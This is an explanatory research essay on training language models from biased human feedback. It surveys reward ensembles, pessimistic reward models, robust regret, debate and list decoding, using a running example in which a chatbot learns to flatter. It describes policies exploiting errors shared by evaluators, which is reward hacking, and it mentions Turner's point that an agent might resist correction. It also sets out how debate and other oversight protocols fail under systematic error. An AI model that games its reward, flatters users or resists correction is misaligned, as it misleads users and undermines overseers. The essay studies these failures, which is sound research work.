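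The list example shows that a shared error need not come from a bias in the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same wrong way when a policy moves far from the training data. More varied training data might correct an error like this, but it would not correct one that the raters keep making.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble that averages its scores grows, the policy's true performance approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward, provided the models' errors average out to zero. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so four times as many models halve it. If the models share a bias, performance instead approaches that of a policy trained on the biased reward. In the earlier example, where biased raters favour the flattering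 reply by 0.65, a very large ensemble would only estimate 0.65 more exactly. The result is theoretical, and the researchers ran no experiments with ensembles.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a developer cannot detect an error shared by every judge from the scores alone. If every judge gives a flattering reply 3 points, the reply may be worth 3 points, or it may be worth 1.5 and every judge may overrate it by 1.5. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

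Partly shared errors also limit the value of adding judges. If J judges have equally large errors, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth this many independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2. Afrin and Shihab estimated that panels of four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5. But they measured the errors against another reward model, and they prove that random noise in the reference model's scores can't be distinguished from an error the judges share, so the true figure may be higher.

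Another experiment compared the rules on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer for 13 problems, choosing by the average score for 12, and using the best single reward model for 9. These differences are too small to show that the minimum is better than the average, and every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most of the 44 problems that had one.

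*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested training a policy against several evaluators on the same kind of problem. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the policy had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators approved. This is good evidence that a policy can find and exploit errors that evaluators share, although these errors came from AI evaluators, not human labels.

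Some newer methods still depend on the models' errors being independent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the worst case over the reward functions implied by several policies trained directly on comparisons. It treats each function as an independent estimate of the true reward. If all the comparisons come from raters with the same bias, the estimates share that bias, so their errors are not independent.

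### Training one pessimistic reward model

A developer can also search for a bad case instead of relying on one of five models to represent it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which continues training an ordinary reward model on two goals at once. The model must still predict the human comparisons, and it must give low scores to whatever responses a policy would choose to maximise those scores.

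Each round of PET has two steps. A language model first generates 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model selects the highest-scoring one. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model to make this quantity smaller:

(average score of the selected responses − average score of typical responses) + w × prediction loss

The typical responses come from a model trained to imitate the dataset. The prediction loss measures how badly the reward model fits the comparisons, and the weight w determines how much of that fit the algorithm will sacrifice for pessimism. PET can lower a response's score with almost no increase in prediction loss if the comparisons contain little information about it, but the loss rises if raters have clearly preferred similar responses.

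Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models learned from a standard dataset of human comparisons, and a separate language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, judged whether each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones. The policies trained with PPO won this often:

| Reward model | With a penalty for moving away from the starting model | Without the penalty |
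|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe over-optimisation, which PET prevented. But the best PET policy was barely better than the best ordinary one, so on this task PET mainly replaced the penalty. PET helped more with best-of-n sampling, where it raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent with 64 responses.

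In a second test, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. PET scored 98.3 per cent for positive sentiment, against 95.0 per cent for the next-best method. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the results.

PET's guarantee depends on the agreement assumption. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any comparable policy that the data covers well. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that this reward generated the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. When raters are biased, the labels are instead generated by the rater-approval objective, which scores responses by whether raters would approve of them, mistakes included, so the guarantee applies to that objective.

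The flattery example shows how little pessimism can help in this case. Suppose there are only two replies, the reference model flatters 20 per cent of the time, and the policy always gives the reply with the higher score. The ordinary reward model scores the flattering reply 0.65 higher than the other. If w is 10 and the prediction loss is an average over many labels, PET reduces this lead to 0.31, so the policy still always flatters.

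A smaller w would reduce the lead further, but in this example PET can at best produce a tie. If the accurate reply scored higher, the policy would choose it, and PET would start lowering that reply's score instead. The prediction loss would also lower it relative to the flattering reply's score, because most raters preferred flattery.

### Allowing every reward near the learned one

An ensemble and PET both look for reward functions that fit the labels. A developer can instead consider every reward function within a certain distance of the learned one, whether or not it fits the labels. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) study this approach in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They begin with distributions over reward functions, since users differ, but show that only the average reward for each response matters. For each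 prompt, they then consider every list of rewards whose l1 distance from the learned list (the sum of the absolute differences) is at most δ, the adversary's budget.

The result depends greatly on whether the developer optimises for the worst value or the worst regret. Suppose two replies have learned rewards of 1 and 0, the budget is 2, and the policy gives the higher-scoring reply with probability p.

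For worst-case value, the adversary does most damage by taking the whole budget away from the reply that the policy gives most often. The policy's worst average reward is therefore:

p − 2 × (the larger of p and 1 − p)

If p is at least one half, this equals −p, which is highest when p is one half. If p is below one half, it equals 3p − 2, which rises as p approaches one half. The best policy therefore gives each reply half the time, regardless of which has the higher learned reward. With two replies, this happens whenever the budget is larger than the gap between the learned rewards.

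For worst-case regret, the adversary adds the whole budget to one reply, so that the policy loses by not always giving it. Wang and colleagues prove that the largest possible regret is:

the largest value of (rᵢ + δ) − (average learned reward + δπᵢ), over all replies i

Here rᵢ is the learned reward for reply i and πᵢ is the probability that the policy gives it. The first bracket is the reward for always giving reply i after the adversary has raised it, and the second is what the policy receives. In the example, raising the higher-scoring reply gives a regret of 3 − (p + 2p) = 3 − 3p. Raising the other gives 2 − (p + 2(1 − p)) = p. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

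3 − 3p = p, so p = 0.75

The regret rule therefore hedges, giving the higher-scoring reply 75 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring one 25 per cent of the time.

| Policy (higher-scoring reply / other reply) | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 75 / 25 | −0.75 | **0.75** |
| 50 / 50 | **−0.5** | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards rank the replies correctly, the regret rule achieves at least as high a true reward as the value rule with the same budget. Human bias can make this ranking wrong. If the ranking is completely reversed, then by the reverse of their argument, the value rule does at least as well as the regret rule.

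In the flattery example, biased labels put the flattering reply 0.65 ahead, when it should be 0.85 behind. With a budget of 2, the policy flatters about 66 per cent of the time under the regret rule and 50 per cent under the value rule. The intended objective is inside the set, because correcting the bias takes only 1.5 points of the adversary's budget. The regret rule's guarantee therefore holds, with a true regret of 0.56 against a bound of 0.89, even though the policy still flatters in about two conversations out of three.

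With a budget of 1, the intended objective is outside the set. The regret rule then produces a policy that flatters 82.5 per cent of the time, and its upper bound on regret is 0.29, while the true regret is 0.70. The developer could not tell from the biased labels that the budget had to be at least 1.5. A larger budget is safer but makes the policy less responsive to the learned reward, and both rules approach an even split as the budget grows. The budget also has to cover the total error across all replies, so a bias that raises the reward for many flattering replies requires a larger budget than an error on one reply.

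*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the adversary earlier in the process. It defines an uncertainty set around the source of the preferences, which may be a group of raters or a reward model, and trains the policy against the worst source in the set. In the example, 66 per cent of raters choose flattery, but only 30 per cent would choose it without the bias, so the set would have to extend from 66 to 30 per cent to include the intended preferences. The developer again has to know roughly how large the bias is.

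### How the regret rule performed

To use the regret rule on a language model, Wang and colleagues modified GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the others. Their version adds a bonus to responses with a high learned reward that the policy rarely gives. This prevents the policy from concentrating on a single response that the reward model may have overrated. In the simple version, one sampled response gets the whole bonus. The best version shares the bonus among the responses and increases the budget as the policy moves away from its starting point.

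The policy was a language model with half a billion parameters. A separate gold reward model scored its responses during training, and these were the highest average improvements over the starting policy:

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
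| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

These results support the argument that worst-case value is too cautious when the learned ranking is mostly right. The simple version of the regret rule scored below both GRPO and PPO, so the rule alone was not enough to beat ordinary training. The worst-case value runs used a fixed budget, so part of the difference between 0.79 and 1.43 may come from the growing budget rather than the switch to regret.

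The ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO here, whereas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles matched or beat a single reward model. Wang and colleagues did not test the minimum, and they left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Coste and colleagues needed to get the best results from ensembles with PPO.

Wang and colleagues never used the gold model to supply rewards during policy training, but they did use it to label 20,000 pairs of responses. They trained the learned reward model on those labels until it agreed with the gold model on 85.7 per cent of comparisons. Their procedure also uses the gold model to estimate the starting budget and tune other settings. A peak gold reward is the highest point on a training curve, and a developer without a gold model could not identify that point.

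Two further tests used reward models that were not trained on the gold model's labels. With one, which agreed with the gold model on only 73.6 per cent of comparisons, over-optimisation was stronger and the methods differed more than in the main test. With the other, which agreed on 95.2 per cent, all the methods performed similarly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the regret rule helps most when the learned reward is informative but imperfect. High agreement with a gold model doesn't establish that either model is right, because both may have learned the same bias.

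### What a gold reward model can test

When the same gold model labels the training data and evaluates the results, its scores define the true objective. The labels therefore agree with that objective, apart from any random flips, so the agreement assumption holds by design. If the gold model rewards flattery, the learned reward model will probably reward it too, and the experiment will count a more flattering policy as an improvement.

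Such an experiment can still test whether a method copes with too few labels, a reward model that is too small, or random mistakes. All three cause over-optimisation, and researchers can use a gold model to measure them cheaply and repeatedly. But the experiment cannot show that a method protects the intended objective from human bias, because the labeller prefers exactly what the judge counts as good.

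The experiments differ in this respect:

| Experiment | Source of the training labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Gold model, with 25% random flips in some runs | The same gold model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries and chatbot replies | Human raters | A larger reward model trained on the same human data, and PaLM 2 |
| Xu and colleagues, summaries | Human raters | Qwen-2.5-32B |
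| Xu and colleagues, film reviews | A language model | The same language model |
| Wang and colleagues, main test | Gold model | The same gold model |

Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same human labels as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. The other, PaLM 2, was a general language model not trained on those labels, and it detected more over-optimisation. An independent judge is therefore more informative, but it may have its own biases. We can't tell from a policy's good score with Qwen or PaLM 2 whether the method removed a human bias or the judge has the same one.

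Adding more random noise doesn't solve this problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) added the randomness of the Bradley–Terry formula to 300,000 labels, which changed 33.6 per cent of them, all through random error. The scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, although the fit was slightly less tight.

### Tests that add a shared bias

Some recent experiments do add a systematic error to the labels, but for other purposes. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped 6.56 per cent of labels to favour longer replies in one experiment and 4.17 per cent to favour more sycophantic replies in another. It then tested whether the flipped labels could be found with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions. It did not train a policy to be robust to the bias.

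*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared methods for training a less biased reward model. It inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of some training responses, 40 per cent of them in one case. It then added the same phrase to the worse response in each test pair and measured how often the reward model still preferred the better one. An ordinary reward model was vulnerable to this change, and when much of the training data contained the phrase, it was generally the least accurate even on unaltered pairs. The experiment did not test whether a policy trained against the worst plausible reward would avoid the phrase.

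None of these studies combines deliberately biased labels with worst-case training of a policy, but such a test would not be difficult to build from existing parts. A gold model could label pairs of responses, and researchers could flip labels towards flattery on some topics until the flattering reply won most comparisons there. The flips would have to be concentrated, because if a few were spread over many topics, the right reply would still win most comparisons. The researchers could then train policies with an ensemble minimum, PET and the regret rule, and have the gold model judge them by its original preferences. Repeating the test with different budgets would show how far the set has to extend beyond the labels before it includes the intended objective again.

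## Admitting objectives that contradict some of the feedback

When raters share a bias, the agreement assumption can exclude the intended objective from the plausible set, and the worst-case bound then no longer limits the true loss. A developer can respond by setting a tolerance, which is how much of the feedback an objective may contradict and still enter the set. A low tolerance may still leave out the intended objective. Raising it may let in so many other objectives that the feedback no longer guides the policy, and sometimes no tolerance avoids both problems.

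### Three replies and two wrong labels

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a chatbot can give a flattering reply (F), an accurate one (A) or a non-committal one (N). On reflection, people would want the accurate reply most and the flattering one least, so the intended order is A, N, F. But the raters have a weakness for flattery, and they prefer F to A, F to N and A to N. Each label is the majority verdict of many raters, so random errors have averaged out. Of the three labels, only the one that ranks A above N is right.

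To keep the arithmetic simple, let every objective give 1 point to its first choice, 0.5 to its second and 0 to its third. That leaves six possible objectives:

| Order, best to worst | Labels it contradicts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| F, A, N | None | 0 |
| A, F, N | F over A | 1 |
| F, N, A | A over N | 1 |
| A, N, F (intended) | F over A, F over N | 2 |
| N, F, A | F over N, A over N | 2 |
| N, A, F | All three | 3 |

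The policy may choose between replies at random, and the developer looks for the mix with the highest worst-case score. Minimax regret gives the same mix here, because the best available score is 1 under every order.

At tolerance 0, only F, A, N is plausible. The developer has the chatbot flatter every time, expects a score of 1 and gets 0.

At tolerance 1, the set also contains A, F, N and F, N, A. F ranks above N in all three orders, so the policy never gives N. If it gives F with probability f and A otherwise, it scores 1 − f/2 under A, F, N and f under F, N, A. Raising f lowers the first score and raises the second, so the worst score is highest when the two are equal, at f = 2/3. The score under F, A, N is higher. The developer therefore expects a score of at least 2/3, but the intended objective is still outside the set, and the true score is 1/3.

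Tolerance 2 is the first to admit the intended order. It also admits that order's reverse (F, N, A) and a second pair of opposite orders (A, F, N and N, F, A). Reversing an order swaps its scores of 1 and 0, so a policy's scores under an order and its reverse always add up to 1, and no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. To guarantee 1/2, a policy must give A and F equally often, because of the first pair, and A and N equally often, because of the second. It must therefore give each reply a third of the time, which is what a developer with no feedback would have chosen.

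Suppose an audit has found that raters overvalue flattery, so the developer ignores both labels that involve F and trusts only the one that ranks A over N. Three orders satisfy that label: F, A, N; A, F, N; and A, N, F. The best mix is A two-thirds of the time and F one-third.

| What the developer assumes | Orders admitted | Policy | Worst score in the set | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label is wrong | 1 | Always F | 1 | 0 |
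| At most one label is wrong | 3 | F 2/3, A 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| At most two labels are wrong | 5 | F, A and N 1/3 each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only A over N is reliable | 3 | A 2/3, F 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Trusting one label leaves as many orders as tolerance 1 does and gives the same guarantee, which now holds. Knowing where the errors are can therefore be more useful than knowing their maximum number. An exact count would help more than an upper limit. If the developer knew that exactly two labels were wrong, only the orders A, N, F and N, F, A would remain, and the best mix would also score 2/3. But an audit usually gives a rough estimate or an upper limit.

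Averaging makes the location of the errors matter even more. With equal weights on the admitted orders, F has the highest average at tolerances 0, 1 and 2, so the true score is 0 each time. When the developer trusts only the feedback that ranks A over N, A has the highest average and the true score is 1.

### What a reversed objective costs

The limit of one half does not depend on there being three replies. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a general version using proportional regret, which measures the share of the available value that a policy loses:

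proportional regret = (best possible score − policy's score) / (best possible score − worst possible score)

Multiplying every score by ten or adding a constant to all of them does not change proportional regret, so this measure avoids the problem of scale that affects ordinary regret. Suppose scores can range from 2 to 10 and a policy scores 7. Its proportional regret is 3/8. Reversing the objective swaps the best and worst outcomes, so the regret becomes 5/8. In general, a policy with proportional regret p under one objective has proportional regret 1 − p under its reverse, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. If the plausible set contains a reward function and its reverse, every policy therefore has a worst-case proportional regret of at least 1/2.

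Turner shows that a set representing near-total ignorance always meets this condition. A set that contains every reward function whose scores lie within some range also contains reversed pairs, and the theorem applies wherever the agent has a meaningful choice.

A tolerance below half the labels cannot admit both an objective and its complete reverse, because every label that fits one contradicts the other. But the same difficulty can arise on a single topic. Suppose a dataset covers 50 topics equally, with two possible kinds of reply on each, and a bias makes every label on one topic wrong. A tolerance of 2 per cent is just enough to admit the intended objective, but it also admits objectives that reverse the labels on any one of the other 49 topics.

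If every topic counts equally towards a single total, the policy with the best worst case follows the labels on every topic. It loses at most 2 per cent of the total, so the guarantee holds, but the chatbot still makes the raters' mistake every time on the biased topic. If the developer instead required a good worst case on each topic separately, the policy would have to give each kind of reply half the time on all 50 topics. That would halve the damage on the biased topic but lose half the value on the 49 topics where the labels were right.

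Later correction can reduce the loss. Turner considers an agent that acts for t steps before a supervisor gives it the best policy for the true objective. If the agent could always return to its starting point within k steps, its proportional regret is at most:

1 − γ^(t + k)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, ten steps before the correction and five steps to return, the agent loses at most 14 per cent of the available value, however large the plausible set is. The bound does not help an agent that must make an irreversible choice early. Turner also calls it optimistic to assume that the supervisor can install any policy, since an agent might resist. Biased feedback adds another difficulty, because the supervisor must know the true objective by the time of the correction. Raters who prefer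 flattery would correct an accurate chatbot towards flattery.

### Which wrong objectives enter the set

How a developer can remove an unwanted objective depends on why it fits the feedback. Completely reversed objectives greatly weaken the guarantee but are easy to remove. An objective and its reverse disagree about every comparison, so a single trusted label rules out one objective in every such pair. In the example, trusting the label that ranks A above N removes the orderings F, N, A; N, F, A; and N, A, F.

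Other objectives are accidental correlates, which fit the feedback because two things happened to go together in the training data. Turner gives the example of agents that learn to value staying alive and gaining resources because these helped them complete their training tasks. For the chatbot, the flattering replies might be the longest and the non-committal ones the shortest, in which case a preference for length would produce the raters' three labels. The developer can rule out this objective by collecting comparisons in which the flattering reply is short. Raters who overvalue flattery can still supply these comparisons, provided they do not overvalue length too. A higher tolerance weakens this test. If the preference for length contradicts 5 per cent of the enlarged dataset, a tolerance of 5 per cent will still admit it.

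The rater-approval objective, which copies the raters' mistakes, is the hardest to remove. It is in the set even at tolerance 0, so lowering the tolerance can exclude the intended objective but not this one.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a system that answers questions. In its imagined example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they cannot follow.

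Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into terms that people understand. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

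If the training labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them equally well. If they contain any, the human simulator fits better because it copies them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since the problem is hard enough without them. With biased labels, a developer who relies on the agreement assumption would reject the direct translator.

The three-reply example gives a rough idea of how much the policy's score falls when the set includes the rater-approval objective. That objective ranks the replies F, A, N. This order remains in the set when the developer trusts only the preference for A over N, and it is why the policy still flatters a third of the time. Without it, both remaining orders would put A first, so the policy would always give the accurate reply and score 1 instead of 2/3. To exclude it, the developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons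 that the raters are wrong to prefer F to A.

### Letting a debater overwrite human answers

In debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a person settles the small questions the argument ultimately depends on. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 to supervise work too complex for people to check directly. Even a perfectly conducted debate can reach the wrong conclusion if people's answers to the small questions are systematically wrong.

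*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate rule that allows for a limited amount of systematic human error. The rule assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Irving hopes that other methods can deal with errors whose location is known.

One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every set of errors affecting at most that fraction of questions.

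The three-reply example shows how much the outcome depends on ε. Suppose Bob may overwrite one of the three labels (tolerance 1), and Alice argues that F is better than N. She can support this directly, with the label F over N, or indirectly, with F over A and A over N. The two arguments share no label, so Bob cannot break both with one change, and Alice wins. But her claim is false, because two labels are wrong, one in each argument. If Bob may overwrite two labels, Alice cannot establish how any two of the replies compare.

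The rule also depends on whether the fraction refers to the questions people normally face or to those that trained debaters end up asking. People might be wrong about only 2 per cent of ordinary questions, while half of all debates end on one of those questions because it suits one of the debaters. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then give no assurance about debates. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask but may not know the distribution of ordinary ones. In either case, the claim that people are wrong at most a fraction ε of the time is an assumption, as Irving stresses.

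A classifier that covers every possible question is too large for Bob to write out. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The judge asks Cliff whether a question is marked, then resets Cliff to the saved state so that Cliff's answers cannot depend on earlier ones. The judge also asks Cliff about a random sample of questions, to check that Cliff does not mark too many. This keeps Bob's choices consistent, but Cliff must anticipate much of the debate, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building the classifier as the debate proceeds, but does not know how to do this when different parts of the debate rely on the same questions.

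### How much error to allow

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. One was that no experiment seems able to measure ε, because many important questions have no known right answer to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can answer some questions better. Comparing their answers with ordinary ones would give some idea of ε if the developer also knew the distribution of questions, which is hard. Otherwise, Irving would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then reduce it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing".

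The fallback sets ε to the largest tolerance at which the feedback is still useful, which gives no reason to believe that the true error rate is lower. In the three-reply example, a developer following this rule would choose tolerance 1, which excludes the intended objective.

Dai also asked which questions have an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, and suggested that there might be few. Dai's analogy replaces the human judge with a source that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice wants to establish whether one program stops and cannot prove it without consulting the source. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob can overwrite all the relevant ones without exceeding the limit. Dai was not sure how well the analogy applied to human judgement, and Irving's reply did not address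 it. The analogy does match a bias confined to one topic, where every answer about that topic can be wrong while the overall error rate stays low.

### Counting the errors within an argument

More recent work avoids part of this problem by counting errors only among the answers that an argument uses. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives change. An argument that depends on a handful of answers about one program fails this test, however many other programs exist. Chen and colleagues argue that the requirement suits human judgement because people make mistakes, so a result that would change with a few of their answers does not mean much.

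*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar requirement into the rules of debate. Alice divides a claim into smaller claims. Bob then either picks one of them for closer examination or shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in them, in which case Alice loses.

In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the assumption is not justified, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick from those 66 has about a one in four chance of exposing the error, and ten picks would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single wrong one would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so Alice loses for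 relying on such a fragile argument.

The saving grows when each paper's correctness has to be broken down into smaller claims. If claims are split into 99 smaller ones at each of three layers, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If every layer is as robust as the 66-paper argument, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching an error by picking claims at random from top to bottom, so he will almost certainly find one within a few hundred attempts.

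*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the second debater. The checker saves the state of a single AI system and returns to it before each new question, so the system cannot adjust its answers to fit earlier questions. For an ε-robust computation, the checker must consult the human judge roughly 1/ε times. In a test with an image classifier in place of the human judge, the checker consulted the classifier about 76 times, even for a computation that would otherwise have needed 67 million consultations.

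These protocols compare an AI system's work with a judge's answers, which they treat as correct, so they tolerate human bias only as far as the argument is robust. If the judge wrongly accepts 16 of the 66 papers, 50 sound ones remain and the conclusion stands. With one more wrong acceptance the conclusion is false, and random checking will not reveal this, because the same judge will accept the same papers again. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions or taking a majority vote among several people. This removes errors that vary with the wording or the person, but not a bias that most people share.

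*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, considers this likely in alignment research itself. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The paper argues that AI research agents could therefore produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even without intending to deceive. According to the post version, debate may not solve this because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that tend to be wrong together.

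Better protocols of the same kind would not remove the limit. Li and colleagues prove that when a protocol treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but no information about how they reach them, it cannot find flawed claims with substantially fewer questions than theirs. They conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption. Their theorem concerns the number of questions, not human bias, but the three-reply example supports a similar conclusion, since the developer did best by knowing something about how the raters went wrong.

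### Keeping a list instead of a single answer

If at least half of a dataset is unreliable, no method can always recover the right answer from it. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) illustrates this with a dataset whose real points form one cluster, while an equal number of fake points form an identical cluster some distance away. Nothing in the data shows which cluster is real, but an algorithm could return the centres of both, and one of them would be right.

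This is list-decodable learning. The algorithm receives data of which only a fraction α is genuine, assumes nothing about the rest, and returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) traces the idea to 1950s work on error-correcting codes, in which a receiver who could not tell which message a badly corrupted signal had carried would list all the possibilities. Researchers have since found list-decoding methods for several statistical problems, including linear regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of inputs.

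The method works because fake points that resemble the genuine ones barely move the answer, while fake points different enough to move it a long way form a separate group. Charikar and colleagues prove that, when the task is to estimate an average from data with spread σ, the best answer on the list is wrong by roughly σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If a tenth of the data is genuine (α = 0.1), that error is about three times the spread.

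This approach can recover a minority view in human feedback that majority labels hide. Suppose 30 per cent of raters follow the intended order A, N, F and the other 70 per cent follow F, A, N. Majority votes produce the same three labels as before, two of them wrong. But if the developer keeps each rater's answers together, the raters form two groups, and the list contains both orders. The best worst-case policy for these two orders gives A two-thirds of the time and F one-third, and its true score is 2/3. The developer would get the same score by knowing that only the label A over N is reliable, but this approach does not require knowing in advance which labels are wrong.

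The list does not show which group to believe. Charikar and colleagues expect that a number of verified examples proportional to log m would be enough to choose among m candidates, so very little trusted data could identify the right one. In this example, one trusted comparison of F and A would be enough.

The method's weakness is that it needs some unbiased data. If every rater favours flattery, no group follows the intended order, and the list will not contain it. The same is true if raters who are usually reliable share the bias on the topic in question. An auditor could look for disagreement between groups of raters before relying on this method.

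### Answering only where the candidates agree

A system can also decline to act on disputed objectives. In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski describes a consensus rule, under which a system predicts only if all its leading hypotheses agree to within a small margin. The rule comes from "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, a branch of learning theory in which a learner may admit ignorance but must not give a wrong answer.

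Demski was concerned about hypotheses that predict well for long enough to gain credibility and then mislead the system at a critical moment. Suppose 99 out of 100 hypotheses are corrupt and coordinate. Under the consensus rule, they still cannot produce a seriously wrong prediction, because the one good hypothesis would disagree and the system would give no answer. But the corrupt hypotheses can also block the good one's prediction at any time by disagreeing with it, which Demski found concerning.

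The same rule can decide which comparisons between replies a system may rely on. At tolerance 1, all three admitted orders rank F above N, so the system accepts this comparison, which is wrong. At tolerance 2, the set includes the intended objective, so the system no longer accepts false comparisons. But the set also includes pairs of orders that are the reverse of each other, so the system can't rank any two replies. If the developer trusts only the ranking of A over N, the system accepts that comparison and leaves the other two undecided. Like the worst-case bound, the rule protects against error only if the intended objective is among the candidates.

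Silence is useful if the system can pass the question to someone who will answer it correctly. If the question goes back to the same raters, they will prefer flattery again. The chatbot also has to reply in a conversation, and declining to take a position amounts to the non-committal reply, which scores 0.5 under the intended objective.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a softer version of the rule to several generative models, of which the developer assumes that at least some number s are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws a response from it. It then accepts the response with this probability:

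(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the response) / (average over all the models)

If the algorithm has accepted nothing after a set number of attempts, it abstains. A smaller s or fewer attempts make the output safer but lead to more abstentions.

Suppose a developer has three models and assumes that two are safe. If one model gives a certain response half the time and the others never do, the two lowest probabilities are both zero, and the algorithm always rejects the response. If two models give it half the time and the third never does, the algorithm accepts it 75 per cent of the times it comes up. If all three give it half the time, the algorithm always accepts it. This filters out the peculiarities of a single model well. But three models trained on the same raters' preferences may all have learned to flatter, and the algorithm would then readily accept flattering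 replies.

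## Learning the intended objective by modelling how people err

A developer can model how people's intentions turn into mistaken feedback, then infer the intentions from the feedback, instead of widening the set of plausible objectives. In the flattery example, a developer who knows that the bias adds 1.5 to the reward gap can subtract it from the observed gap of 0.65 to recover the true gap of −0.85.

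The difficulty is that this calculation has one equation and two unknowns:

observed gap = intended gap + bias

The comparisons determine only the left-hand side. If the developer estimates the bias at 1.2, the intended gap comes out at −0.55, and the accurate reply ranks first. If the developer estimates it at 0.5, the gap comes out at 0.15, and the system learns to flatter. Both estimates fit the comparisons perfectly, so the developer needs some other basis for choosing between them.

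### What complete data would leave open

In a 2015 post, Paul Christiano set aside every practical obstacle to inferring what a person wants. He imagined an AI system with unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The system has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and considered it wide open, because the table doesn't mark which of the person's choices are mistakes.

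A system with a perfect model of a person can imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs a model of the person's errors, so that it can discard the mistakes and keep everything else. Christiano therefore wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Researchers usually judge machine learning models by their accuracy, but that standard doesn't help to separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

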